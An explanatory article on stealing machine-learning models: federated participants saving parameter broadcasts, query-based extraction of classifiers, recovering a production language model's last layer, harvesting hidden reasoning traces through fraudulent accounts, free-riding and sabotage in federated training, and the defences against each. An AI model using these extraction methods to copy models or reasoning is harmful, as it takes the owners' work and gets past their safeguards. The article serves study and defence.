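# Model theft by participants in federated learning: copying the training broadcasts, and how this differs from querying a finished model

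## How federated training works and who sees the model

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate holders. The party that wants the model coordinates the training. It sends the unfinished model to the holders, each holder trains it briefly on its own records and sends back the result, and the coordinator combines the results and starts again. Researchers at Google coined the term in 2016 with phones in mind. The messages people type are good material for training a keyboard to predict the next word, but few people would agree to upload them all. Hospitals, banks and research laboratories have since adopted the method for records they cannot pool.

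The learner is the party that runs the training and wants the model, and it usually owns the central server. The participants, which much of the literature calls clients, are the devices or organisations that hold the data. A broadcast is what the learner sends out in each round, and an update is what a participant sends back. Federated training protects the data by leaving it with the participants, but it gives the model no comparable protection. A participant that saves the broadcasts may end up with a close copy of a model the learner paid to build.

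### One round of federated averaging

A model of this kind is a fixed formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the formula's outputs fit the data, and anyone who has both the formula and the parameters can run the model. The gradient measures how steeply the error rises as each parameter increases, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the error. Training has converged when further steps hardly change the parameters.

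The standard procedure, federated averaging, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Write w_t for the parameters at the start of round t. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a round into five steps:

1. The learner picks participants. If they are phones, it draws on those that are idle, plugged in and on wi-fi.
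2. The learner broadcasts w_t to them, along with a training program.
3. Each participant k starts from w_t and takes a number of gradient steps on its own data. A step replaces w with w − η × gradient, where η, the learning rate, sets how far to move. Call the result w_k.
4. Each participant returns w_k, or only the change from w_t to w_k, and the learner collects these updates.
5. The learner averages them, weighting each participant by its number of examples: w_(t+1) = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k, where n_k is participant k's count and n is the total for the round.

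The next broadcast is then w_(t+1).

For example, two clinics might train a model with a single parameter, a guess at how many days a patient stays. Clinic A has 300 records that average 4 days, clinic B has 100 that average 8, and the learner's first guess is w_t = 2. If the error is half the squared difference between guess and record, the gradient at each clinic is the guess minus the clinic's average: 2 − 4 = −2 at A, and 2 − 8 = −6 at B. With a learning rate of 0.5 and one step each, A returns 3 and B returns 5. The learner weights these values by each clinic's share of the records to get w_(t+1) = 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.5.

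Repeating the calculation gives 4.25, 4.63 and 4.81 for the next three broadcasts, which are approaching 5, the average over all 400 records. Neither clinic has shown anyone a record, but by doing what the learner asked, each now holds 4.81, less than 4 per cent below the average the learner wanted.

In plain federated averaging, the learner has to send participants the current parameters w_t every round, because the averaging depends on a common starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 examples, and then averaged the parameters of each pair. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone.

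### Phones and organisations

Federations come in two main kinds, and a participant's view of the model differs a good deal between them.

In training across phones ("cross-device" in the literature), participants come and go. Kairouz and colleagues put the typical population at a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round and 500 to 10,000 rounds before the model converges. They expect a given phone will usually take part in a training task only once. Training among organisations ("cross-silo") typically involves 2 to 100 participants. These are almost always online and can take part in every round, so each can collect the whole series of broadcasts.

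Ownership also differs between federations of phones and federations of institutions. In *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) note that the systems running across phones belong to technology companies, since nobody else has access to user networks of that size. The company owns the model, and the participants are its customers' devices. When the participants are hospitals or banks, they generally want the model for their own work. The 21 practitioners and researchers whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed described difficult negotiations over costs, privacy and incentives before such a federation starts, and legal contracts are one way to establish trust. Those contracts presumably also settle who owns the model. A hospital that keeps its copy may be doing what it joined to do. Copying becomes theft if the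 agreement reserves the model for someone else, such as a company that supplies the software and plans to sell the finished product.

The models that travel between organisations can be large. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a federation of three US nuclear-security laboratories (Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos) that tested the method by further training Llama 3, a family of language models with published parameters. The largest version they used has 70 billion parameters, and one copy takes about 130 gigabytes. The laboratories have since moved the system to classified machines and used it to train on proprietary data. In a separate project, four supercomputer sites tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for chemistry, and eight rounds reduced its test error from 1.39 to 0.37. With so few rounds and sites, each broadcast contains a substantial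 share of the finished work. Kotevska and colleagues count each client with access to the global model as a leakage risk.

### Who can read which messages

Messages travel in two directions. The downlink carries broadcasts from the learner to the participants, and the uplink carries updates back. Who can read what depends on where a party sits:

| | Downlink (broadcasts) | Uplink (updates) |
|---|---|---|
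| The learner, at its server | All of them, since it sends them | All of them, or only their sum under secure aggregation |
| A participant | Every broadcast in the rounds it joins | Only its own |
| An outsider on the network | Whatever crosses the connection it taps; nothing readable if the connection uses encryption | The same |

Encrypting the connection is normal practice. The three laboratories, for example, send everything through encrypted SSH tunnels. This keeps outsiders from reading the traffic, but the encryption ends at the participant's machine, where the training program has to work with the parameters.

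A participant can also work out a little more than the table shows. In the example above, clinic A knows it sent 3 and sees that the next broadcast is 3.5. If it also knows how many records each clinic has, it can solve for B's update, which was 5. With thousands of participants in a round, the same calculation gives only the average of the others' updates, and a phone that joins one round in several hundred rarely sees two consecutive broadcasts.

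Security researchers also classify these parties by whether they follow the protocol. An honest-but-curious party follows it but keeps and analyses everything it receives. A malicious party may break it. For example, a malicious server might falsely tell participants that others have dropped out, or fill a round with fake participants to isolate one real person's update. A malicious participant might send a corrupted update to spoil the model or skew its predictions. Researchers mostly use "honest-but-curious" to describe the server, because the usual worry is that the learner will pry into people's data. Kairouz and colleagues define it for participants too, as clients that can inspect every message from the server but cannot tamper with the training. Such a participant can keep a copy of the broadcasts without changing the updates it sends, so the learner cannot detect the copying from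 those updates.

### What secure aggregation and differential privacy hide

An update can reveal the data used to compute it. A keyboard model commonly has at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary whose gradient is non-zero only if the user typed that word, so anyone who reads the update can list the words the user typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) make this point in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*. They also note that the learner doesn't need to read individual updates, because it can compute the average from their sum. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic procedure that gives the learner only that sum.

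The core of it is a set of masks that cancel. Take the two clinics again, and let each send its change multiplied by its number of records: 300 × 1 = 300 from A, and 100 × 3 = 300 from B. Beforehand the clinics agree on a secret random number, say 7,341, and all arithmetic wraps round at 10,000, like an old odometer. A adds the number and sends 7,641. B subtracts it and sends 2,959. Each message on its own looks random. Their total is 10,600, which wraps to 600, and 600 divided by 400 records is 1.5, the same step from 2 to 3.5 as before. (The record counts can travel under masks of their own.)

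With more participants, every pair shares a mask. Some phones drop out partway through and leave masks that nothing cancels. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, each phone therefore gives the other phones encrypted fragments of its secrets in advance, so that those still connected can help the server remove the leftover masks. A second mask protects a phone whose message was only late. The protocol still works if up to a third of the participants drop out. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a newer protocol that needs only one message from each contributing phone. Google is applying it to usage statistics, not to model training.

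All of these methods apply to the uplink, where participants send their updates to the learner. Bonawitz and colleagues require that users learn nothing from the protocol, but that requirement covers only the summing. Once the learner has the sum, it adds the average change to w_t and broadcasts the new parameters in readable form, because the next participants have to train from them.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer about a single person from the model. A training procedure is differentially private if the probability of its producing any particular model stays nearly the same whether or not one person's data is included. The learner usually achieves this by capping the size of each update and adding random noise to the total. This does not prevent copying, because the noise goes into w_(t+1) itself and participants receive the same noisy model that the learner deploys.

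### A deployed system: Google's keyboard

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, is probably the best-documented system in use. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that every production language model in Gboard that Google trains on user data uses federated learning with differential privacy. The models are small. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives sizes of 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, or about 10 to 26 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained more than twenty such models, two of them also with secure aggregation.

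Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that training a Japanese model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, on average in a little over two rounds each. For an English model, no phone took part more than eight times in the first 5,000 rounds, and any phone that took part again did so at least 561 rounds later. Each phone therefore received a tiny fraction of the broadcasts, but any phone that joined near the end received nearly the finished parameters.

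The same paper describes a new system that Google has begun to use in place of this one. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it once, and the training rounds run inside enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of Google's own server hardware. No phone receives the intermediate parameters. Google's stated reasons for the change are verifiable privacy for users, better coverage of devices and fewer operational problems; the end of the broadcasts is a side effect. The new system does not meet the older definition of federated learning, which requires that raw data never leave its holder. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider definition that includes it, based on the holder's control over the data rather than where the computation happens.

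The change makes less difference to theft for Gboard than one might expect, because Google installs the finished models on phones anyway, and someone with full control of a phone can read the parameters there. Saved broadcasts are more useful to a thief when the learner never hands the model out. Xu, Xu and Yang (2020), in *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping*, observe that learners often keep the parameters on a central server and let users only submit inputs and receive outputs.

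## Theft by querying a finished model, from 2016 onward

Customers can query a model even when its parameters stay on a server. Each output reveals a little about the model, and a customer who collects enough outputs can build a copy. This is query-based extraction, which is what most people mean by model theft.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tried to copy models by querying the prediction services that Amazon, BigML and other companies had begun to sell. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) Some of these services let a model's owner charge others for each prediction, and Google's minimum price was $0.50 per 1,000 predictions. The services returned a confidence score with each predicted class, in Amazon's case to 16 significant digits, and the attacks that needed the fewest queries used that score.

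### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is a common model that estimates the probability of one of two outcomes. With d features, it has d weights, w_1 to w_d, and a constant b. It computes a score t = w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d + b and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Anyone who knows p can recover the score, because t = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each answer therefore gives the thief one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find all the weights and the constant.

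Suppose a hospital sells predictions of whether a patient will return within a month. Its model uses two features, the number of earlier admissions (x_1) and the number of follow-up appointments (x_2). The thief asks about three invented patients:

| Query (x_1, x_2) | Confidence p | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.50 | b = 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.50 | w_1 + b = 2.50 |
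| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.50 | w_2 + b = −0.50 |

So b = 0.5, w_1 = 2 and w_2 = −1. For a patient with two earlier admissions and three appointments, the thief can now compute t = 4 − 3 + 0.5 = 1.5 and p = 0.82 without paying the hospital. The three queries must not lie on one line. If the thief had asked about (2, 0) instead of (0, 1), the score would have been 4.50, which the thief could already work out from the first two answers, and w_2 would have stayed unknown.

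The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most on models that Tramèr and colleagues trained from public data, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data, so a model trained on millions of records can cost as little to copy as one trained on a thousand.

With more than two classes, each class has its own weights. A digit classifier on Amazon's live service, with ten classes and 64 input features, had 10 × 65 = 650 parameters. Tramèr and colleagues, who had trained the model in their own account, copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds for 7 cents. Decision trees sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests, so they can't be copied by solving equations. But the confidence score often differs from one end point of the tree to another, so a thief can change one feature at a time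 and see when the input crosses into a different branch. On BigML, this attack recovered every path of a tree with 26 end points in 1,150 queries.

### Training a substitute

If the service returns only the predicted class, the thief can use the victim to label examples and train a new model on them. Tramèr and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the examples. For logistic regression the best was to train a rough copy, ask the victim about the inputs on which that copy was least certain, and retrain. The average number of queries, with the share of inputs on which copy and victim then agreed, was:

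| Victim | With confidence scores | With classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 (100%) | 827 (over 99%) |
| Logistic regression, more classes | 260 (100%) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (about 99%) |

For the neural network, Tramèr and colleagues doubted that stealing the model this way would save any money over paying for predictions honestly.

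The method scales to large victim models. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) applied it to an image classifier trained on a billion private images, using part of a public collection of 1.3 million pictures as queries.

Training one model on the outputs of another is also called distillation, and most of it is legitimate. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

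### Accuracy, agreement and exact copies

How good a copy is depends on the measure. Jagielski and colleagues define accuracy as the share of inputs on which the copy gives the true answer, and fidelity as the share on which it gives the victim model's answer, right or wrong. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the victim model on every possible input, and an exact copy has the same parameters.

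Suppose the hospital's model is right about 90 patients in 100. One copy is right about 92, and its 8 mistakes are all on patients the hospital's model gets right. This copy is more accurate than the hospital's model, but the two disagree about 18 patients, so they agree on only 82 per cent. A second copy that makes the same ten mistakes as the hospital's model, and no others, is less accurate than the first copy but agrees with the hospital's model on every patient.

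A competitor who wants to sell the same predictions needs an accurate copy, while someone who wants to find inputs that fool the victim model, such as a spammer studying a mail filter, needs a copy that agrees with it, though not necessarily closely. In parallel work mentioned by Tramèr and colleagues, Nicolas Papernot and co-authors built substitute networks that agreed with the victim on only about 80 per cent of inputs, yet inputs designed to fool the substitute still had a high probability of fooling the victim.

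Queries alone cannot produce a provably exact copy of a typical neural network, because different parameters can give identical outputs. In a common design, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Doubling everything that goes into a unit and halving the weights on what comes out leaves the network's output unchanged, as does swapping two units. A thief can therefore learn from outputs, at most, which family of equivalent networks the victim's network belongs to, whereas a participant in federated training receives the parameters themselves.

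Functional equivalence can also be out of reach. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks whose output is zero except on a tiny fraction of inputs, which the thief has to find by trial and error. With 30 units per layer and 8-bit pixels as input, the search takes on the order of 256^10 (about 10^24) queries. Nobody would train such a network, and small ordinary ones are much easier to copy. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of two-layer networks directly. A year later, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) reported copies whose outputs lie within 2^(−45), or about 3 × 10^(−14), of the victim's on all but one input in a billion.

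### Production language models

None of these near-exact methods carries over to a commercial language model, for reasons given in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). The methods change an input by tiny amounts and measure how the output changes, but text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words). Language models also contain components that the methods cannot handle, return outputs of limited precision, and are orders of magnitude larger than any network copied this way.

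Carlini and colleagues targeted only the last layer. A language model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h; in the Llama family, for example, it had 32,000 tokens, while h ranged from 4,096 to 8,192. Because each list of scores is computed from only h numbers, at most h of these lists can be linearly independent, and any further list is a combination of earlier ones. Counting the independent lists therefore reveals h, the model's width. The same lists also reveal the layer's parameters, up to an unknown linear transformation.

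The attack recovered the last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and revealed their widths, 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo cost under $200, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. They had OpenAI's approval and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

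Since then, most reported thefts from language models have copied their behaviour. The most valuable material is the reasoning that current models write out before they answer, because it shows a student model how to reach the answer. Companies therefore hide most of it from customers. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models through ordinary customer access, at an estimated cost of $720 per 10,000 traces. They found that the attacks no longer worked after they had told the companies about them.

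Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment to show how much such traces help in training a student model. A student with 7 billion parameters, trained only on the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, scored 68.4 per cent on a mathematics test. Adding a rough reconstruction of the hidden reasoning raised the score to 76.0 per cent.

### Copying on an industrial scale

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes the largest reported campaigns. Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

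Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach.

Google and OpenAI have reported similar campaigns. Google counted over 100,000 requests in a single campaign against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) describes an operation that began in early July and aimed to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this.

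Nearly all of these figures come from the companies that say they are the victims, and Anthropic uses its own figures to argue for export controls on chips. China has rejected the accusations. The counts also measure the copiers' effort, not their gains. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) argues that the gains are very uneven. A laboratory with no training pipeline for a skill can improve massively by distilling a little data from the best model, but most distillation is the routine work of cleaning and refining existing data.

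OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes an internal experiment in which OpenAI trained two student models, both starting from the same model, on a stronger model's work. One trained on the stronger model's exact reasoning and the other on only the summaries that users see. The first generally did better on cybersecurity tests. Both then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that afterwards the student trained on exact reasoning did better at the largest computing budget tested, but the other did better at smaller ones.

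### Defences and what they assume about the thief

**Limits on queries.** A provider can cap each customer's queries or raise the price. This works only if the thief needs many queries and cannot spread them over many identities. The hospital's model can be stolen with three queries, and the campaigns against Claude had more accounts than they needed. Anthropic has therefore tightened identity checks for the kinds of account that fraudsters used most, such as educational ones. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* (2026) reports that the company also now caps persistent abusers' usage and bills them for the queries it blocks.

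A provider can return coarser or altered outputs, on the assumption that a thief depends on detail that honest customers can do without. The mildest change is rounding. If the hospital rounds its three confidence scores to 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the thief computes b = 0.49, w_1 = 1.95 and w_2 = −0.98, which is still a good copy. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals did nothing to stop their attack on models with several classes. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that uses only the predicted classes. In their experiments, removing the scores meant that theft took 20 to 100 times as many queries, but it also takes the scores away from honest customers.

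Hiding a language model's reasoning follows the same logic, and the companies have put most of their recent effort into it. OpenAI tested its safeguards with automated attackers that adapted to them. Their average success rate in recovering reasoning from an earlier request was 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the data harvested from Claude fell by around 90 to 99 per cent, based on what it calls early evidence. This figure is hard to check from outside, and it may miss harvesting that Anthropic has not detected.

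Legitimate developers bear some of the burden. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, a program that sends encrypted reasoning back to the newest Claude models gets an error if it has changed the earlier conversation. Developers whose programs shorten long conversations or change tools midway must either rewrite those programs or drop the reasoning and pay for more output.

Hiding or altering outputs may also only delay a capable thief. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the protection fails once the copier trains the student further with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's experiment also suggests this, since most of the advantage of seeing the exact reasoning disappeared after such training.

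One defence is to detect suspicious patterns in queries, which relies on the thief's traffic looking different from that of honest customers. A single request for a careful data analysis is unremarkable, but Anthropic treats tens of thousands of variations as a campaign when they arrive from hundreds of accounts with shared payment methods and synchronised timing. The Tribune reports that its classifier for extraction attempts wrongly flags less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate traffic.

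Resellers make detection harder by mixing a copier's requests with those of unrelated customers. Copiers can also avoid the provider's interface. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have been buying logs of other people's conversations through legitimate accounts. Buying logs requires no queries to the provider, so it leaves no query pattern for the provider to detect.

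## The participant who keeps the broadcasts: the threat as stated in 2019

A participant in federated learning can copy the model without querying the finished version, because the learner sends out the parameters during training. *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning* (Xu and Yang, 2019) describes this threat for any setting in which people keep their data to themselves and answer a learner's queries. Its practical example is Google's federated learning. An adversary can pose as a participant, record every broadcast, and keep the last one as its copy of the model.

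Xu and Yang use "query" for the broadcast, which the victim sends, and "response" for the gradient that a participant sends back. In the attacks on prediction services, the thief sent the queries. In the 2020 revision, written with Kuang Xu, they point out that the problem is unusual because most work on concealing decisions protects information the decision-maker already has, while a learner has to protect something it is still discovering.

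*Optimal Query Complexity of Secure Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Tang, Ho and Liu, 2021) describes the same attack and adds a pricing example. A company hires a market-research firm to find the best price for a new product. The firm raises the price after a sale and lowers it after a refusal. A competitor who joins the test population sees the prices but not who buys, and can still estimate the best price before the product launches. Both papers calculate how many extra queries a learner needs to hide its result.

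### What the adversary wants, sees and knows

The adversary tries to estimate the learner's final model accurately. In the mathematical version, the model is a single unknown number between 0 and 1, and the adversary succeeds if its guess is close enough. Xu and Yang set the adversary's margin of error to at least twice the learner's, because it would be odd to expect an observer who never sees a response to be almost as precise as the learner.

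The adversary sees every broadcast, in order. It also knows the learner's whole strategy, meaning the rule that turns past responses into the next query, but not any random numbers the learner feeds into it. Real participants come fairly close to this. They receive a training program along with the parameters, although *FedThief* (Zhang and Ye, 2025) points out that they typically don't know how the server combines the updates. Someone who only wants a copy hardly needs to know, since the next broadcast already contains the combined result.

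The adversary is honest-but-curious, meaning that it watches but never interferes. Even watching takes some effort on a phone. Kairouz and colleagues assume an attacker with root access, which gives full control of the device's software. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes an Android system whose training software deletes its temporary files once it has sent the update, so a thief has to copy the parameters before then.

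Xu and Yang assume that the adversary sees none of the responses, since participants send them only to the learner. However, *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) shows that subtracting one broadcast from the next gives the average of all the updates in that round, scaled by the learner's step size. Only that average shapes the model, so an adversary who sees every broadcast is missing only the final round's average.

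Xu and Yang are concerned with theft of the learned model. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020) point out in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* that where data is scarce, as in medicine, a model trained on exclusive datasets can have a very high commercial value. Its owner may prefer to sell predictions through an API and cap the number of queries. A participant with its own copy can make unlimited predictions without paying. It can also attempt model inversion, which uses a model to reconstruct features of its training data. Kairouz and colleagues add that access to the parameters may make it easier to find inputs that produce unanticipated outputs.

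### Why the last broadcast is nearly the final model

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its error is (w − 3)²/2. The best value is 3 and the gradient is w − 3. The learner starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.2, so each round replaces w with w − 0.2(w − 3). This multiplies the distance from w to 3 by 0.8, so after t rounds the distance is 3 × 0.8^t.

The broadcast that opens round 20 carries the result of 19 rounds. If the learner stops after round 20 and tells nobody the result, the thief is one step behind:

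| Training stops after | Last broadcast | Final model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 0.600 | 1.080 | 0.480 |
| 8 rounds | 2.371 | 2.497 | 0.126 |
| 20 rounds | 2.957 | 2.965 | 0.009 |
| 30 rounds | 2.995 | 2.996 | 0.001 |

The thief's copy always differs from the final model by the last step, which is usually small because learners tend to stop once training has converged. Lin and colleagues also observe that, in machine learning generally, the parameters change very little from round to round after the first few passes through the data. If a learner stops early, the thief's copy differs more from the final model, but the final model is also worse.

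In this example the thief can even overtake the learner. The last three broadcasts before the end of round 20 are 2.9324, 2.9460 and 2.9568. The steps between them are 0.0135 and 0.0108, so the second is 0.8 times the first. If the steps keep shrinking at that rate, the remaining ones add up to 0.0108 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or about 0.043. Adding this to the last broadcast gives the thief 3.000, while the learner has 2.965. Such a forecast would be far less reliable in real training, because a network has millions of parameters that don't all settle at the same rate, and each round draws on different data.

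The thief also can't be sure which model they have copied. According to Kairouz and colleagues, engineers typically train several variants with different settings and choose among them afterwards, so a saved broadcast may belong to a variant they discarded. But engineers can compare the variants by sending them to devices that took no part in the training and testing them on the data there. A device that receives the chosen variant for testing has the finished model, including the last step that a training broadcast lacks.

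### Phones that see only some of the rounds

Xu and Yang's adversary receives every broadcast, but a single phone receives very few. How much this protects the learner depends on how many phones the thief controls. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the learner draws 1,000 phones at random from a population of a million in each round, independently of earlier rounds. A given phone then has a chance of 0.001 of taking part in any one round, and its chance of taking part at least once in the last 500 rounds is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39 per cent. If the thief controls ten phones, the chance that at least one of them takes part in those rounds is 1 − 0.999^5000, or 99 per cent.

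| Phones the thief controls | Population of 1 million | Population of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 5% |
| 10 | 99% | 39% |
| 100 | practically certain | 99% |

The thief would usually miss the final broadcast. With ten phones in a population of a million, one of them would take part about every 100 rounds, so the thief's latest copy would be about 100 rounds old on average. The missed rounds would make little difference if the model had almost stopped improving by then.

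Actual systems draw phones differently. In the system that Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues describe, tens of thousands of phones may report that they are available during a time window, and the server picks a few hundred. A thief can keep a phone plugged in and available day and night. If that phone were always in a pool of 30,000 from which the server picked 300, it would have a 1 per cent chance of being picked in each round, and would almost certainly take part at least once in the last 500 rounds.

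Google has since added a timer to Gboard that makes a phone wait after each turn before it can take part again, because the privacy guarantee for users is stronger when each phone contributes rarely. Xu and colleagues report that with a 24-hour timer, a phone training the Spanish model sat out at least 313 rounds between turns. Daly and colleagues give 144 hours as an example of a longer wait. A timer stops one phone from collecting a long run of broadcasts, but a thief needs only one late broadcast. Spreading the turns evenly makes a given phone more likely to get one. The Spanish model had about 4.21 million phones, with 6,500 in each round. If they took turns in perfect rotation, each phone would take part about every 647 rounds and have a 77 per cent chance of a turn in the last 500. With independent random draws, the chance would be 54 per cent.

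The thief must also get its phones accepted by Google's server, which uses an Android feature called remote attestation to check that the device and app are genuine. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues present this as partial protection against compromised phones that send corrupted data. It should also hinder copying, because a thief cannot simply simulate a thousand phones on a server, and a phone altered enough to reveal the parameters may fail the check. But the thief would need only a few real phones that pass the check and still let their owner read the app's memory.

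### Organisations that take part in every round

If five hospitals train together and all take part in every round, each of them sees every broadcast, as the adversary is assumed to. A thief then needs no luck or extra devices, but it must be a member. Fraboni and colleagues note that such projects are usually exclusive, so the learner knows who holds a copy, and an outsider can't quietly sign up. The more plausible thief is a partner with interests of its own. Zhang and Ye observe that participants in business alliances and industrial consortia may be competitors as well as collaborators.

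A hospital in this position has more information than the adversary in the mathematical analysis, who sees only queries. It knows its own update and has patient records, some of which it can hold back as a test set. It can test each saved broadcast on the held-back records and keep the best one, which would help if the learner's last rounds went badly or the hospital missed some of them.

The hospital can also keep training the copy. Suppose its own records put the best value of w at 3.1 instead of 3. One more step from the last broadcast, 2.957, takes w to 2.985, which is further from the learner's final 2.965 but closer to 3, the best value for everyone's data. If the hospital's patients were unusual and its records put the best value at 2, one step would take w to 2.765 and make the copy worse for everyone else's patients, though perhaps better for its own. Whether further training improves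 a stolen model therefore depends on the thief's data and what it wants the model for.

### Participants who contribute nothing

A participant who copies the broadcasts may still contribute usefully, whereas free-riders, who also want the model, only pretend to contribute. Lin and colleagues, who introduced the idea of free-riding to federated learning, assume that participants earn money or the right to use the final model. A free-rider may lack suitable data, worry about data privacy or want to save computing power, and so send the learner an invented update. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a 2025 survey of attacks and defences, separates free-riders who have no data or computing power from "selfish" ones who have both but withhold them.

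The simplest free-rider returns the parameters unchanged. Suppose a third clinic joins the two from the earlier example, claims to have 400 records and returns every broadcast as it arrived. It now accounts for half the average, so the model moves half as far in each round. Starting from 2, the broadcasts are 2.75, 3.31, 3.73 and 4.05. The two honest clinics alone would have reached 4.81 after four rounds. The model still approaches 5, but more slowly. Fraboni and colleagues prove more generally, under simplifying assumptions, that training with free-riders converges on average to the model that the honest participants would have produced without them. The random variation around that model grows with the amount of data the free-riders claim to have.

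A learner can easily spot an update that changes nothing, so free-riders disguise theirs. In Fraboni and colleagues' version, the free-rider adds random noise to the parameters it returns. In Lin and colleagues' version, it subtracts its two most recent broadcasts and sends the difference. This difference is the average of everyone's updates from the previous round and looks much like a real update. Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 100 participants learning to read handwritten digits, one of them a free-rider. One common detector rated an update made of small random numbers as the least suspicious. A better detector caught the random numbers but missed the recycled average when the learner's step size was small. Lin and colleagues then added a measure of how widely the numbers within an update vary, because they vary less in recycled updates.

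None of this helps against a participant who trains properly and saves what it receives. The two kinds of misconduct also violate different obligations. In the setting that Lin and colleagues describe, an honest participant may be entitled to the model, and the free-rider takes it without doing the work. Xu and Yang's learner wants to keep the model from everyone who observes its queries, however much work they do. Someone can commit both kinds at once, and this is the case Fraboni and colleagues mean when they describe an owner who would rather sell access than share the model.

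### Participants who sabotage the shared model

The attackers in *FedThief* want a better model than everyone else's, so they send the server corrupted updates that damage the shared model and privately build another for themselves. Each attacker keeps three models: one trained on its own data in cooperation with the other attackers, a copy of the damaged shared model that it updates from the server's broadcasts, and one that imitates the effect of the sabotage. It then combines their predictions, using some of its own data to set the weight of each.

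Zhang and Ye tested this with 50 participants, of whom 20 or 40 per cent were attackers, on three collections of small images. The hardest was CIFAR-10, ten classes of colour pictures. With plain federated averaging and no attack, the shared model classified 61.28 per cent of the test pictures correctly. When 40 per cent of the participants added a small, consistent error to their updates, the shared model's accuracy fell to 41.43 per cent, while the attackers' combined model reached 52.24 per cent. The attackers' model was nearly 11 points more accurate than the one left to the honest participants, but 9 points less accurate than the one everyone would have had without the attack.

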